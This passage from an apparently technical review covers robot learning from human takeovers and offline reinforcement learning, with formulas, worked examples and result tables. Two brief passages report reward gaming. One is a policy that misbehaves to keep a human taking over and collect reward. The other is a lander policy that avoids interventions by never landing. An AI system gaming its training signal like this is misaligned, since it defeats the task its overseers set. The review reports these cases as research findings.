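the expected number of takeovers to come, with a minus sign and with later ones counting less. Luo and colleagues set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0.99, so an action that makes a takeover inevitable 20 steps later still has a value of about −0.82. If a takeover would have happened whatever the robot did, every action in that state has the same low value and none gets singled out for blame.

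RLIF doesn't copy the overseer's corrections, so they can be clumsy as long as they come at the right times. Luo and colleagues' main theoretical result reflects this. Let $V^*$ be the expected return of the best possible policy, $V^{\text{exp}}$ that of the overseer's own actions, and $V^{\text{ref}}$ that of the policy the overseer has in mind when judging the robot. If RLIF finds a policy $\tilde\pi$ that maximises the intervention reward, then

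$$V^* - V^{\tilde\pi} \le \min\{V^* - V^{\text{ref}},\; V^* - V^{\text{exp}}\} + \frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $\delta$ is how much worse than the overseer's choice an action can be before the overseer steps in, and $\epsilon$ measures how often the learned policy acts differently from the overseer's two policies. The corresponding bound for DAgger has only $V^* - V^{\text{exp}}$ in place of the minimum, so good judgement doesn't tighten it. But the proof assumes that the overseer's own actions would never trigger a takeover, which is doubtful for someone whose judgement is much better than their control.

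In simulation, Luo and colleagues used trained experts of different quality. The expert took over with 95% probability when an accurate value function gave the expert's action a clearly higher value than the robot's, and with 5% probability otherwise. The table gives success rates for turning a pen in a robot hand and scores for a two-legged walker, where 100 matches a good reference policy.

| Task | Expert's own level | RLIF | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
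|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Pen | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walker | 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Walker | 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |

RLIF did far better than a poor expert it learned from, but only if the takeovers came at sensible times. When Luo and colleagues timed the takeovers with a value function trained on data from a very poor policy, instead of an accurate one, the walker's score with the weakest expert fell from 103 to 34.

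On a real robot arm, with a person deciding when to step in, RLIF learned to fit a peg into a hole with 1.5 mm of clearance. It started from five imperfect demonstrations and, after about 20 minutes of training, succeeded in all 20 test attempts. It also learned to unfold a cloth, succeeding in 95% of attempts.

The simulated results may not carry over to people, because the simulated expert judged single actions. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six learning methods by how they performed with real overseers and with several simulated ones. The ranking under a simulated overseer that reacted to stalled progress matched the human ranking exactly, while the ranking under one that reacted to single bad actions matched it less well. The exact match is limited evidence, because they had tuned the progress-based overseer on human data and compared only six methods.

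### Proxy Value Propagation

RLIF also trains on the overseer's actions, but they earn the same reward of 0 as any other step that doesn't lead to a takeover, so nothing marks them as good. Peng and colleagues' Proxy Value Propagation (PVP) labels both the correction and the action it replaced. During a takeover the system records the human's action $a_h$ and the action $a_n$ that the policy would have taken. It then trains a value function on

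$$|Q(s,a_h) - 1|^2 + |Q(s,a_n) + 1|^2,$$

which pushes the value of the human's action towards 1 and that of the policy's towards −1.

States without a takeover have no label, so PVP derives their values from the states that follow. It trains $Q(s,a)$ to match $\gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, where $s'$ is the next state. An ordinary state that leads to one with a good action available gets a slightly lower value than that action. Repeating this passes values back along the whole recorded run. The ordinary data thus contributes a record of which states lead to which others.

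Unlike RLIF, PVP doesn't penalise the steps that led to a takeover. The state in which the person took over contains an action with a value of 1, so the states before it get positive values too. That is fine if the person stepped in promptly, but if they stepped in late, the original mistake is left uncorrected.

In a driving simulator with heavy traffic, PVP's policies reached their destination in 86% of test drives after 40,000 training steps, with a person in control for 37% of those steps. The success rate was 47% for IWR and 5% for HG-DAgger, with people in control for more than three quarters of training. Without the step that passes values back, PVP's success rate fell to 22%. In a second simulator, discarding the data from uncorrected driving lowered it from 73% to 33%. Peng and colleagues repeated the human experiments only a few times and reported the best saved version from each,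 but these drops are too large to be explained by that alone. Peng, Liu and Zhou later combined the approach with imitation learning to train real mobile robots without a reward or pretraining (*Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, 2025).

Peng and colleagues also tried a simpler design that gave a reward of 1 for each step under human control. The policy learned to misbehave so that the person would keep taking over. *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (2021) warns of a similar problem when a policy collects the task reward while a guardian is helping it. If nothing limits the number of takeovers, the policy relies on the guardian and can't finish the task alone.

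Teegavarapu and colleagues use two value functions in their method, Q-OIL. The one that guides the policy rewards takeovers by adding a bonus to the overseer's actions. The other passes values back to earlier states without the bonus, so a state doesn't become attractive merely because a takeover follows it. They report success rates 10–50% higher than those of competing methods.

### MILE

Instead of attaching a fixed label to silence, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model the decision to step in. A person usually has to decide before seeing the robot's next action, so the decision depends on what they expect the robot to do. In the model, the probability of a takeover in state $s$ is

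$$p(\text{takeover}\mid s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_h}\Big[\Phi\big(\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\hat\pi}[\ln \pi_h(a|s) - \ln\pi_h(a'|s)] - c\big)\Big].$$

Here $\pi_h$ is the person's own policy, $\hat\pi$ is what the person expects of the robot, $c$ is the effort of stepping in, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose $c = 1$ and the person would be 60 times as likely to choose the action they have in mind as the one they expect from the robot. The formula then gives a 99.9% chance of a takeover. If the ratio is only 1.2, the chance is 21%.

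Korkmaz and Bıyık train one network to stand in for $\pi_h$ and another for $\hat\pi$. Half of the loss measures how well the two networks together predict when takeovers happen, and the other half measures how well the first copies the person's actions. The first network then becomes the robot's policy. It learns from each moment without a takeover that the person would probably have done something close to what they expected from the robot. When stepping in takes a lot of effort, $c$ is high and the lack of a takeover is weaker evidence.

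With 15 training episodes and no demonstrations, MILE had the best or joint best result on all four simulated tasks, while RLIF was unreliable, probably because it had too little data. MILE had an advantage in these comparisons because the simulated overseers followed the formula it assumes. A test with a real robot and person is more convincing. The robot had to put an eight-sided block through a matching hole. MILE reached 80% success after four rounds of three runs each, while HG-DAgger-style methods barely improved. In a study with ten people, the model also predicted takeovers better than an ordinary classifier.

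The formula depends only on the current state, so it can't represent someone who waits to see whether the robot will recover. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge this limitation, and they also acknowledge that people may be wrong about what the robot will do.

### Learning from late takeovers

Late reactions cause errors in any method that labels a fixed number of steps before the takeover as bad. Suppose a car starts to drift 20 steps before the driver takes over, and the method marks only the last five steps as bad. The first 15 steps of the drift then count as approved driving. A window of 30 steps would cover the whole drift, but would also mark ten steps as bad when nothing was wrong.

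Using silence can therefore be worse than ignoring it. In a simulated highway test with human overseers, Zhu and colleagues found that EIL's policy drove faster than any other they compared and ended every run in a crash or off the road. It travelled an average distance of 130, compared with 510 for HG-DAgger, which ignores silence.

Their own method, Learning from Delayed Intervention (LfDI), asks the expert afterwards how late each takeover was. The answer is a number from 1, for stepping in at a minor mistake, to 4, for stepping in when a crash had already happened or was unavoidable. The method then works as follows:

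1. It cuts the recorded runs into stretches of equal length and notes which ended in a takeover and how tolerant the expert was at the time.
2. It pairs a stretch that ended in a takeover with a silent one, provided the expert was at least as tolerant in the first as in the second. The takeover stretch must then contain the worse mistakes.
3. It trains a cost function $c(s,a)$ so that the takeover stretch has the higher total cost. If $C_i$ and $C_j$ are the totals for two stretches, the model's probability that $i$ is worse is $e^{C_i}/(e^{C_i}+e^{C_j})$.
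4. It trains the policy to copy the expert where the expert had control, and to keep the cost low in every state.

The condition in step 2 matters because a very tolerant expert may allow worse mistakes than those that make a strict expert intervene. The method compares only total costs, so it doesn't have to assign the same cost to every step before a takeover. Steps that also occur when the expert doesn't intervene can keep a low cost. Zhu and colleagues also train the cost function by disturbing the expert's actions at random and setting the cost equal to the size of the disturbance. Without this additional training, 99% of highway runs ended early.

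| Highway driving | Distance | Runs that ended early |
|---|---|---|
| EIL | 130 | 100% |
| HG-DAgger | 510 | 85% |
| LfDI | 928 | 34% |
| LfDI, without extra unsupervised runs | 833 | 50% |
| LfDI, with inaccurate delay ratings | 706 | 58% |

The full version of LfDI also learned from runs that nobody supervised, but it kept most of its lead without them. Its cars drove about 5% slower than HG-DAgger's. The gains were smaller elsewhere. At a roundabout, LfDI completed 72% of runs and HG-DAgger 61%. At a junction, both methods completed about the same share of runs, and LfDI had slightly fewer crashes.

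On the simulated humanoid, Zhu and colleagues gave each method 150 late takeovers by a trained expert. LfDI earned an average reward of 3,863, compared with 3,344 for HG-DAgger and 2,433 for EIL. HG-DAgger had earned 4,165 with prompt takeovers, so LfDI recovered more than half of the reward that HG-DAgger lost when takeovers were late. However, a method in which the expert compared pairs of runs earned 3,739, and its difference from LfDI is well within the variation between results.

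### Avoiding takeovers without doing the task

A policy can avoid takeovers without completing its task. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) gives the example of a simulated lunar lander whose overseer stops it if it descends too fast near the ground. A policy trained with RLIF learned to stay away from the ground, so it was never stopped but also never landed.

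Whether avoiding takeovers is enough to do the task well depends on how much the takeovers reveal about the task. If the overseer steps in at every departure from the best action, only the best policy avoids takeovers, but if the overseer objects only to a single bad action in a single state, almost every policy does. Pronovost and colleagues measure this as the largest difference in true reward between any two policies with the fewest possible takeovers. When the difference is small, any of these policies does the task well. Otherwise, the choice between them depends on something else, such as the built-in preference for varied actions in RLIF's learning algorithm, which is unrelated to the task.

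Increasing the penalty for takeovers doesn't solve this. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021), larger penalties made a simulated running robot safer but lowered its return on the task.

Pronovost and colleagues' remedy is to stay close to an earlier policy $\pi_0$ that already knows something about the task, for example from behaviour cloning. Their method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), maximises

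$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(-g(s_t,a_t) - \omega\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)]\big)\Big],$$

where $g$ is the probability of a takeover, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new policy's choices differ from the old one's, and $\omega$ sets the importance of staying close. They proved that the idealised version never needs more takeovers than $\pi_0$. In their experiments, RLIF did well when takeovers were very informative and worse as they became less so, while RIFT improved on the earlier policy across a broad range of overseers. It landed the lunar lander. Ordinary demonstrations are thus still useful even when silence covers the ordinary states, because they show what the task is.

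Another option is to add a reward for finishing the task. *Res-HIL* (2026), a method for training robot hands, combines such a reward with a penalty on the steps before each takeover. The penalty grows as the takeover approaches, and it applies only to the first few takeovers in an episode, so that avoiding takeovers doesn't become more important than finishing the task.

A human overseer might not have left the lander hovering. The people in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study tended to step in when progress stalled, which would eventually have penalized hovering. An emergency stop that responds only to danger doesn't penalize a lander for hovering safely.

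## How does offline reinforcement learning cope with the skew?

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of recorded steps, each containing a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Imitation works only where the data includes the right action. With rewards, training can also use actions that turned out badly, so a policy can learn from a near-failure what it should have done several seconds earlier.

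The usual tool is a *value function*, $Q(s,a)$. It estimates the total reward still to come if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as it can from then on, with later rewards counting less. Training improves the estimates through *Bellman backups*:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the step, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. PVP, Peng and colleagues' method, passes values back in the same way but starts from takeovers instead of rewards.

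### How a near-failure reaches earlier states

Suppose a robot has to carry a glass across a room. The reward is −1 for dropping the glass and 0 for everything else, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The robot can pass through three states:

- **On the table.** With a firm grip, the robot delivers the glass safely. With a loose grip, it lifts the glass and goes on to the next state.
- **Loosely held.** The robot carries the glass, which begins to slip.
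- **Slipping.** If the robot carries on, it drops the glass. If it sets the glass down at once, as an overseer would, it saves the glass half the time.

All the estimates start at zero. After the first round of backups, carrying on in the slipping state has a value of −1, and setting the glass down has a value of −0.5. After the second round, carrying a loosely held glass has a value of 0.9 × −0.5, or −0.45. After the third, the loose grip has a value of −0.405 and the firm grip is still at 0, so the robot now grips firmly, although nobody corrected its grip.

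HG-DAgger would keep only the moment when the overseer set the glass down. The backups in offline reinforcement learning also need the steps that led to that moment, recorded while the robot had control, and at least one recording of a firm grip.

### Actions that nobody tried

The maximum in the formula covers every action, including those with no recordings. Suppose the robot could also toss a slipping glass to its other hand. This would always fail, so its true value is −1, but it isn't in the recordings and the network happens to estimate 0.3. The backups then assign 0.27 to carrying the loosely held glass and about 0.24 to the loose grip. The robot now prefers the loose grip in an ordinary state because of an error about a rare one.

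Such errors are common because the maximum picks the most optimistic guess. If ten untried actions all have a true value of −1 and the network's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest of the ten guesses averages about −0.23, which looks better than the −0.5 for setting the glass down.

A robot that learns by trial and error would toss the glass, drop it and lower the estimate. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) explain in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that nothing corrects the mistake when the dataset is fixed. They add that the backups never use the value of an unrecorded state, since every $s'$ comes from the data. But the finished policy may still reach such states, and a policy trained only on corrections would reach them most of the time.

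### Pessimism

Kumar and colleagues' remedy, conservative Q-learning (CQL), lowers the values of actions that the data doesn't support. One common version finds the value function that minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat\pi_\beta}[Q(s,a)]\Big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - \hat{\mathcal{B}}Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big].$$

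$\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, $\hat\pi_\beta$ gives how often each action occurs in a state's recordings, and $\hat{\mathcal{B}}Q$ is the result of a Bellman backup. The logarithm depends mostly on the highest values in a state, so minimising it pushes those values down the most. Subtracting the average value of the recorded actions pushes their values back up, and the squared term keeps those values close to their backups. In the slipping state, the toss would at first receive 58% of the downward push. No recording pushes its value back up, so it keeps falling until it no longer affects the maximum.

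The number $\alpha$ sets the degree of pessimism. For a version of the method that evaluates a given policy, Kumar and colleagues proved that, with high probability, a large enough $\alpha$ keeps the policy's estimated value at or below its true value in every recorded state. How large $\alpha$ must be for the proof to hold depends on the state with the fewest recordings. Other things being equal, a hundredth as many recordings requires ten times the $\alpha$. Since the formula uses the same $\alpha$ for every state, rare states can make the method more pessimistic everywhere.

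### Staying close to the recorded actions

Another remedy is to penalise the policy itself for departing from the data. Hong, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, write the general objective as

$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi) - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}[\mathcal{C}(s,a)],$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected return and $\mathcal{C}(s,a)$ might be the squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one.

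This works well if most of the recorded actions are good. Suppose that 95 recordings from some state have a steering angle of 0, a poor choice, and five have the right one, 1. The penalty is smallest at an angle of 0.05. Moving from there to 1 raises the penalty by about 0.9$\alpha$, so the move is worthwhile only if it increases the return by more than that. The policy may therefore copy the poor majority even if its value function is accurate.

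CQL can have the same problem, because it raises the values of recorded actions according to how often they occur. This could happen in early rounds of intervention data, because a weak policy may supply most of the actions and a competent person only a few.

### Experiments with unbalanced data

In *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Zhang, Shao and colleagues mixed recordings of expert and randomly acting simulated robots. Each dataset had a million steps, of which 50% to 90% were random. CQL did worse with more random data. The researchers automatically grouped similar steps, then gave the smaller groups more weight and applied stronger pessimism to them. With these changes, performance fell much more slowly as the random share rose on two of the three tasks. In a test with 10% expert data from a simulated running robot, the grouping put about 95%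 of the expert steps in a group with no random ones, without using labels.

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Imbalanced Datasets*, Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) studied a skew closer to that of intervention data. They assumed that state frequencies follow Zipf's law, so a few states have most of the recordings and many have hardly any. The share of the data for a state of rank $x$ is proportional to $1/x^{\eta}$, and a larger $\eta$ means a stronger skew. The recorded actions were of mixed quality in the common states and expert in the rare ones.

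Jiang and colleagues illustrated the problem with a grid of four rooms joined by narrow openings. The program that generated the data took the right action 10% of the time at first, and this rose to 100% on the way to the goal. Most of the data therefore came from the first room and was poor, while the small amount from the last room was good. With weaker pessimism ($\alpha = 5$), CQL learned to leave the first room by combining useful parts of different runs, but failed in the last room because its value estimates there were inaccurate. With stronger pessimism ($\alpha = 20$), it copied the good actions in the last room but also the poor ones in the first, and never got out of the first room. They conclude that pessimism should be stronger where data is scarcer.

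They then made the imbalance worse on a harder task, in which a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze. Of the four levels of imbalance, the mildest and the third both had more than 80,000 steps near the start, but the mildest had about 800 near the goal and the third had 90. CQL's score fell from about 60 to 20.

Sampling the rare steps more often may not help. Jiang and colleagues tried *prioritised replay*, which favours steps whose values the network currently predicts badly, and it lowered CQL's score at every level except the hardest. They suspect that the constantly changing sample made the data look as if it came from a different policy, which added to the mismatch. IWR avoids this problem by keeping a fixed split between corrections and other data. It also trains by imitation, so it has no value estimates to get wrong.

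Their own remedy retrieves the ten states most similar to each state from a larger dataset, averages them, and gives the average to the network as additional input. At the end of training, this method had the best score on 10 of 12 tasks. Its performance held from the least unbalanced dataset to the next, but it failed like the other methods on the most unbalanced maze data. The comparison isn't quite fair, because plain CQL had no access to the larger dataset.

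### Learned weights

Hong and colleagues instead trained a network to choose the weight of each recorded step. Leaving out some practical details, the weights solve

$$\max_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}[w(s,a)\,r(s,a)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad w(s') = \sum_{s,a} T(s'|s,a)\,w(s,a),$$

where $T$ gives the probability of each next state. Without the condition, all the weight would go to the steps with the highest immediate reward. The condition requires the weight flowing into a state to match the weight flowing out, so a good ending can gain weight only together with the steps that lead to it. In practice, the method enforces this only approximately. It also penalises weights that depart too far from the original data, to avoid overfitting to a few rare steps.

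They tested the method on 72 datasets from simulated walking and running robots, with 1%, 5%, 10% or 50% of the runs from a good policy and the rest from a random one. On a one-legged robot with 5% expert runs, equal weights gave a score of 16.3, where 100 is roughly expert level. Weighting each step by the total reward of its run raised the score to 99.7, and adding the learned weights raised it to 107.3. Weighting by total reward alone was nearly as good when all runs began in similar states, as they did here.

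The learned weights helped more when the data consisted of short segments with varied starting points. A run that begins next to the goal can earn a high total reward even if the robot acts badly, so the total is a poor measure of individual actions. Corrected runs have a similar problem, because if a person rescues the robot and finishes the job, the total is high even though the run includes the robot's mistake. Weighting individual steps can avoid this problem, at least in principle.

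### When it beats behaviour cloning

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, argue that a few *critical states* often decide whether a task succeeds. A robot crossing a large room can take many routes, but it must steer precisely through a narrow doorway. Formally, a state is non-critical if it has a large set of actions $a$ with

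$$\max_{a'} Q^*(s,a') - Q^*(s,a) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{H},$$

where $Q^*$ is the value function of the best policy, $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance and $H$ is the effective length of the task, $1/(1-\gamma)$.

In the open room, many actions are good enough, and offline reinforcement learning can quickly identify them from rewards. Behaviour cloning doesn't use rewards, so it tries to reproduce the demonstrator's exact choices and gains nothing from having many good options. At the doorway, the two methods do equally well. Kumar and colleagues proved that offline reinforcement learning can do better overall if critical states make up no more than about $1/H$ of a run of $H$ steps, or roughly one step per run.

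The proof assumes that every state and action appears often enough in the data, and that states appear as often as the best policy would visit them. Corrections alone meet neither condition. Reinforcement learning's theoretical advantage also comes entirely from the non-critical states, where an overseer has little reason to step in, so training on corrections alone would discard the data that produces it.

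Kumar and colleagues also use a standard measure of coverage. Let $d^*(s,a)$ be how often the best policy visits a state and takes an action there, and let $\mu(s,a)$ be how common that pair is in the data. $C^*$ is the smallest number for which

$$\frac{d^*(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)} \le C^* \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and } a.$$

A pessimistic method's shortfall from the best policy scales at most roughly as $\sqrt{C^*|\mathcal{S}|H/N}$ when $N$ is large, where $N$ is the number of recorded steps and $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of possible states.

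This gives a rough estimate of how much data different mixtures need. Suppose the best policy spends 98% of its time in ordinary states, and the data shows the right actions there. If half of the training data consists of corrections, as in IWR, ordinary states are about half as common in training as in use, and $C^*$ is about 2. Twice as much data would make up for that. If the data has no ordinary states at all, $C^*$ is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee, however many corrections people collect. $C^*$ only covers states that the best policy visits, so it does no harm if the data leaves out states that this policy never reaches.

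Data that includes mistakes can improve coverage. Kumar and colleagues compared expert recordings with equally large datasets from a noisy version of the same expert, which included failed attempts. The table gives success rates on three simulated robot tasks. "Tuned" means they also adjusted training to avoid overfitting or underfitting, without any further trials of the policy.

| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL, expert data | Tuned CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
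|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick, place, open, grasp | 14.5% | 12.3% | 23.5% | 85.7% |
| Close, open, grasp | 17.4% | 20.0% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Open, grasp | 33.2% | 22.8% | 51.9% | 92.4% |

Most of the improvement came from the data. Without tuning, CQL was no better than cloning on two of the three tasks. On human demonstrations with a simulated robot hand, even tuned CQL did not clearly beat cloning. It scored 78.1% to cloning's 71.0% at hammering a nail and 79.1% to cloning's 86.3% at opening a door, but these gaps are close to the variation between training runs.

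Kumar and colleagues suggest that noisy data can be collected easily by cloning an expert, running the clone and keeping the recordings. A robot under supervision produces such recordings anyway.

### HIL-SERL

Current robot systems often train on a mix of demonstrations, the robot's own runs and interventions. They are usually not strictly offline, because the robot collects new data between or during updates. But each update also uses stored data from older policies and from people, so overestimation and imbalance remain problems.

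HIL-SERL, the system from *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), stores demonstrations and interventions in replay buffers, collections of past steps that training can reuse. The learning is *off-policy*, so the value function can learn from actions the current policy wouldn't have taken. As in RLIF, a correction can be useful even if the policy doesn't copy it. Because the robot keeps practising, it can also try an overrated action and find out that it fails.

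*ReF-HIL* (2026) tests a newer method against HIL-SERL and HG-DAgger on five real tasks, including precise assembly and handling soft objects. Each task starts with 20 successful demonstrations. The robot then practises by itself, and a person corrects it with a hand-held controller. The corrections don't need to cover ordinary states because the demonstrations and practice runs supply them.

### RECAP

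$\pi^*_{0.6}$ (2025) is a large vision-language-action model trained with RECAP, a method that starts from demonstrations of many tasks. RECAP trains a value function and uses it to estimate each recorded action's *advantage*, which is how much better the action is than what usually happens in that state. It reduces the advantage to a "good" or "bad" label, which the policy receives as an extra input. The policy learns what both kinds of action look like, and engineers set the label to "good" when they deploy the robot. Poor actions can therefore stay in the training data without becoming the robot's normal behaviour.

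In *ALOE*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built their own version of RECAP for comparison. They marked all human corrections as good, along with the robot actions whose advantage was in the top 10%, and marked everything else as bad. They also hid the mark in 30% of training examples, so the policy learned to act without it too.

In the robot example with 58,800 robot states and 1,200 corrections, about 5,880 robot actions would count as good. Corrections would then make up 17% of the good examples, compared with 2% of the robot's experience and half of IWR's mixture. But the 5,880 actions may not be typical of the robot's routine behaviour. Where many actions work equally well, none has a large advantage, so a single cut-off for all states could mark most sound routine behaviour as bad.

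At run time, the robot can exaggerate the difference between its marked and unmarked behaviour to produce more good behaviour. $\pi^*_{0.6}$ warns that doing this too much makes the robot's movements extreme and aggressive.

### ALOE

ALOE, Yang and colleagues' own method, puts all its data into one collection and doesn't treat corrections as a special class. Training begins with 50 or 150 demonstrations per task. In each later round, the robot works under supervision until the data contains a set number of successful runs, usually 50. When the robot fails or is about to do something unsafe, the operator stops it, marks that stretch as a failure, and finishes the task by remote control if the mistake is recoverable.

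These corrections include many ordinary states because the person goes on to finish the task. In a task that involved packing phone accessories into a box, human control fell from 81.2% of the recorded frames at first to 6.0% by the end. As the robot improved, its own runs became the main source of ordinary states.

The policy then imitates every recorded action with the weight

$$w = \exp\!\Big(\mathrm{clip}\big(A(s,a)/\beta,\,-\epsilon,\,\epsilon\big)\Big), \qquad A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

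where $V(s)$ is the average value of the actions that the current policy would choose in that state. The clipping limits the influence of any single example. Yang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5, so an advantage of 0.5 gives a weight of about 2.7 and an advantage of −0.5 gives about 0.37, unless the limit cuts in. If the policy already acts well in an ordinary state, its recorded actions there have an advantage near zero and a weight near one. Training on them keeps its behaviour the same, much as the robot's own data does in IWR.

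Older forms of *advantage weighting* estimate values from the rewards that followed in the recordings. These estimates are misleading if a person took over. In the glass example, suppose the overseer always sets a slipping glass down, but the robot would carry on and drop it. The loose grip's value is −0.405 when estimated from the recordings, because the person saves half the glasses, but it would be −0.81 if the robot were alone. ALOE's backups therefore use actions sampled from the current policy instead of the recorded ones. To limit overestimation, ALOE trains at least two value estimates and uses the lowest when it updates the policy.

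Yang and colleagues compared the final policies over 60 attempts per task. All methods started from the same pretrained model. The cloning method, which they call DAgger, copied only successful runs.

| Task | Cloning | Weights from recorded rewards | RECAP | ALOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pack a phone | 43% | 65% | – | 80% |
| Fold laundry | 43% | 52% | – | 59% |
| Sort products | 82% | 80% | – | 87% |
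| Pack phone accessories | 55% | 80% | 70% | 95% |

With 60 attempts, most of these rates have a standard error of 5 or 6 points. The gains on the two phone tasks are fairly convincing, but the differences in sorting could be due to chance. The RECAP result comes from a competitor's version of the method on one task.

The ablations changed the value function and the weighting rule but not the mixture of data, so they don't show how many corrections or ordinary runs a robot needs. On laundry, success fell from 58.7% to 50.3% when the value function rated only states and not actions. It fell to 45.0% when training also used recorded rewards in place of the backups. Without clipping, success fell by 2 to 5 points on three tasks, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

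Pessimism made a larger difference when the robot sorted objects it had never seen. Averaging two value estimates gave 45% success, taking the lower of the two gave 70%, and taking the lowest of four gave 75%. In a separate comparison on unfamiliar objects, success rates were 69% for ALOE, 63% for cloning, and 39% for weights from recorded rewards. Those weights had done about as well as cloning on familiar objects, so the harm from a poor value function can show up only outside the training data.

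## How well do the resulting policies perform in ordinary states?

Most results so far are overall success rates, such as 87% for IWR and 75% for HG-DAgger on the ring-threading task. These rates don't show how well a policy performs in ordinary states, because a run counts as a success whether the robot stays out of trouble or gets into trouble and recovers. Training on corrections could make recoveries more common and trouble-free runs rarer.

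Suppose a robot gets into trouble in a share $p$ of its runs, recovers in a share $r$ of those, and always succeeds when there is no trouble. Its overall success rate is

$$S = (1-p) + p\,r.$$

Suppose a policy gets into trouble in 30% of its runs and recovers in 20% of those, so it succeeds 76% of the time. After training on corrections, say it gets into trouble in 40% of its runs but recovers in 60% of those. Its success rate rises to 84%, even though it makes more mistakes in ordinary states.

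Engineers can measure how often the robot gets into trouble ($p$) separately from how often it recovers ($r$) by starting some test runs in ordinary states and others in trouble. The success rate of the runs that start in trouble is $r$. The success rate from ordinary starts, $S$, then gives $p = (1-S)/(1-r)$, provided that the staged trouble resembles what the robot gets into by itself.

RaC's policies learned to retry, which can raise the success rate even if first attempts are no better than before. A robot that succeeds in half of its attempts and has time for two will finish 75% of its runs. Hu and colleagues argue that going back often takes less data to learn than mastering the difficult step.

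In *Recova* (2026), DAgger fine-tuning raised a robot's average success rate from 23.8% to 77.5%, a gain that could come from fewer mistakes, better recoveries or both. On one task, drawing a mahjong tile, people took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth, so the robot was probably getting into trouble less often, unless the operators had become more tolerant. The recovery score in *CARE* (2026) measures $r$ but not $p$, because every trial starts from a failure state and the policy succeeds if it reaches a set recovery target in time.

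A success rate also doesn't measure how the robot moves. In the cubic steering example, the linear learner steers about ten times too hard near the middle of the lane, but the car might still complete every lap.

### Chance and small samples

Small losses in ordinary states are hard to detect. If a policy's success rate from ordinary starts falls from 98% to 95%, it fails two and a half times as often. An experiment needs nearly 600 runs of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall, but most tests on real robots have between 20 and 100 runs.

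The same policy can also succeed on one run and fail on the next. In *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a system that corrects a robot policy while it runs, without retraining it. They paired simulated runs with and without the corrector, and repeated each uncorrected run as a placebo. The corrector raised success on a hammer task by 13.5 percentage points (95% interval 9.4 to 17.7). They detected no gain on the other three tasks.

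Of the hammer runs that had failed, 63.5% succeeded with the corrector. But 43.2% succeeded when Sheng and colleagues ran the original policy again, so about two thirds of the apparent rescues needed no corrector. Likewise, a failure from an ordinary start where the robot succeeded before retraining doesn't by itself show that the robot has forgotten anything.

### HG-DAgger's driving results

Kelly and colleagues did split some of their simulated tests by starting state. As in EnsembleDAgger, several networks made up the policy, and their disagreement measured its *doubt*:

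$$d_N(o_t) = \lVert \mathrm{diag}(C_t) \rVert_2,$$

where $C_t$ is the covariance matrix of the networks' outputs for the observation $o_t$. They recorded the doubt at every takeover and averaged the last quarter of these values to get a threshold. States with doubt at or below the threshold formed the estimated safe set. They then started the final HG-DAgger policy inside and outside this set.

| Starting state | Collisions per 1,000 m | Road departures per 1,000 m | Average time off the road |
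|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the estimated safe set | 0.607 | 0.607 | 1.6 s |
| Outside it | 7.533 | 12.092 | 3.7 s |

The policy had about 12 times as many collisions and 20 times as many road departures when it started outside the set as when it started inside it. Even after training on corrections, it performed much better in familiar states.

Familiar states aren't quite the same as ordinary ones, though. The policy's doubt defines the safe set, and the runs that started inside it were not typical driving. To compare similar states, Kelly and colleagues put the nearest obstacle in each lane less than 8 metres ahead, whereas in training the obstacles were about 30 metres apart. They also split the results by starting set only for HG-DAgger, so the figures can't show whether its corrections made driving from the safe set better or worse than behaviour cloning or DAgger would have.

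A small road test compared the three methods using a real car and simulated obstacles. The table covers the first 5,000 samples from each policy.

| Method | Collisions | Road departures | Distance from human steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 1 | 6 | 0.117 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 | 0.106 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 | 0.083 |

Judging by the reported rates, the first two cars each drove about a kilometre. If HG-DAgger's car drove about as far, its true collision rate could still be as high as three per kilometre. The difference in road departures between behaviour cloning and HG-DAgger is harder to attribute to chance, but Kelly and colleagues warn that the test is too small to establish much.

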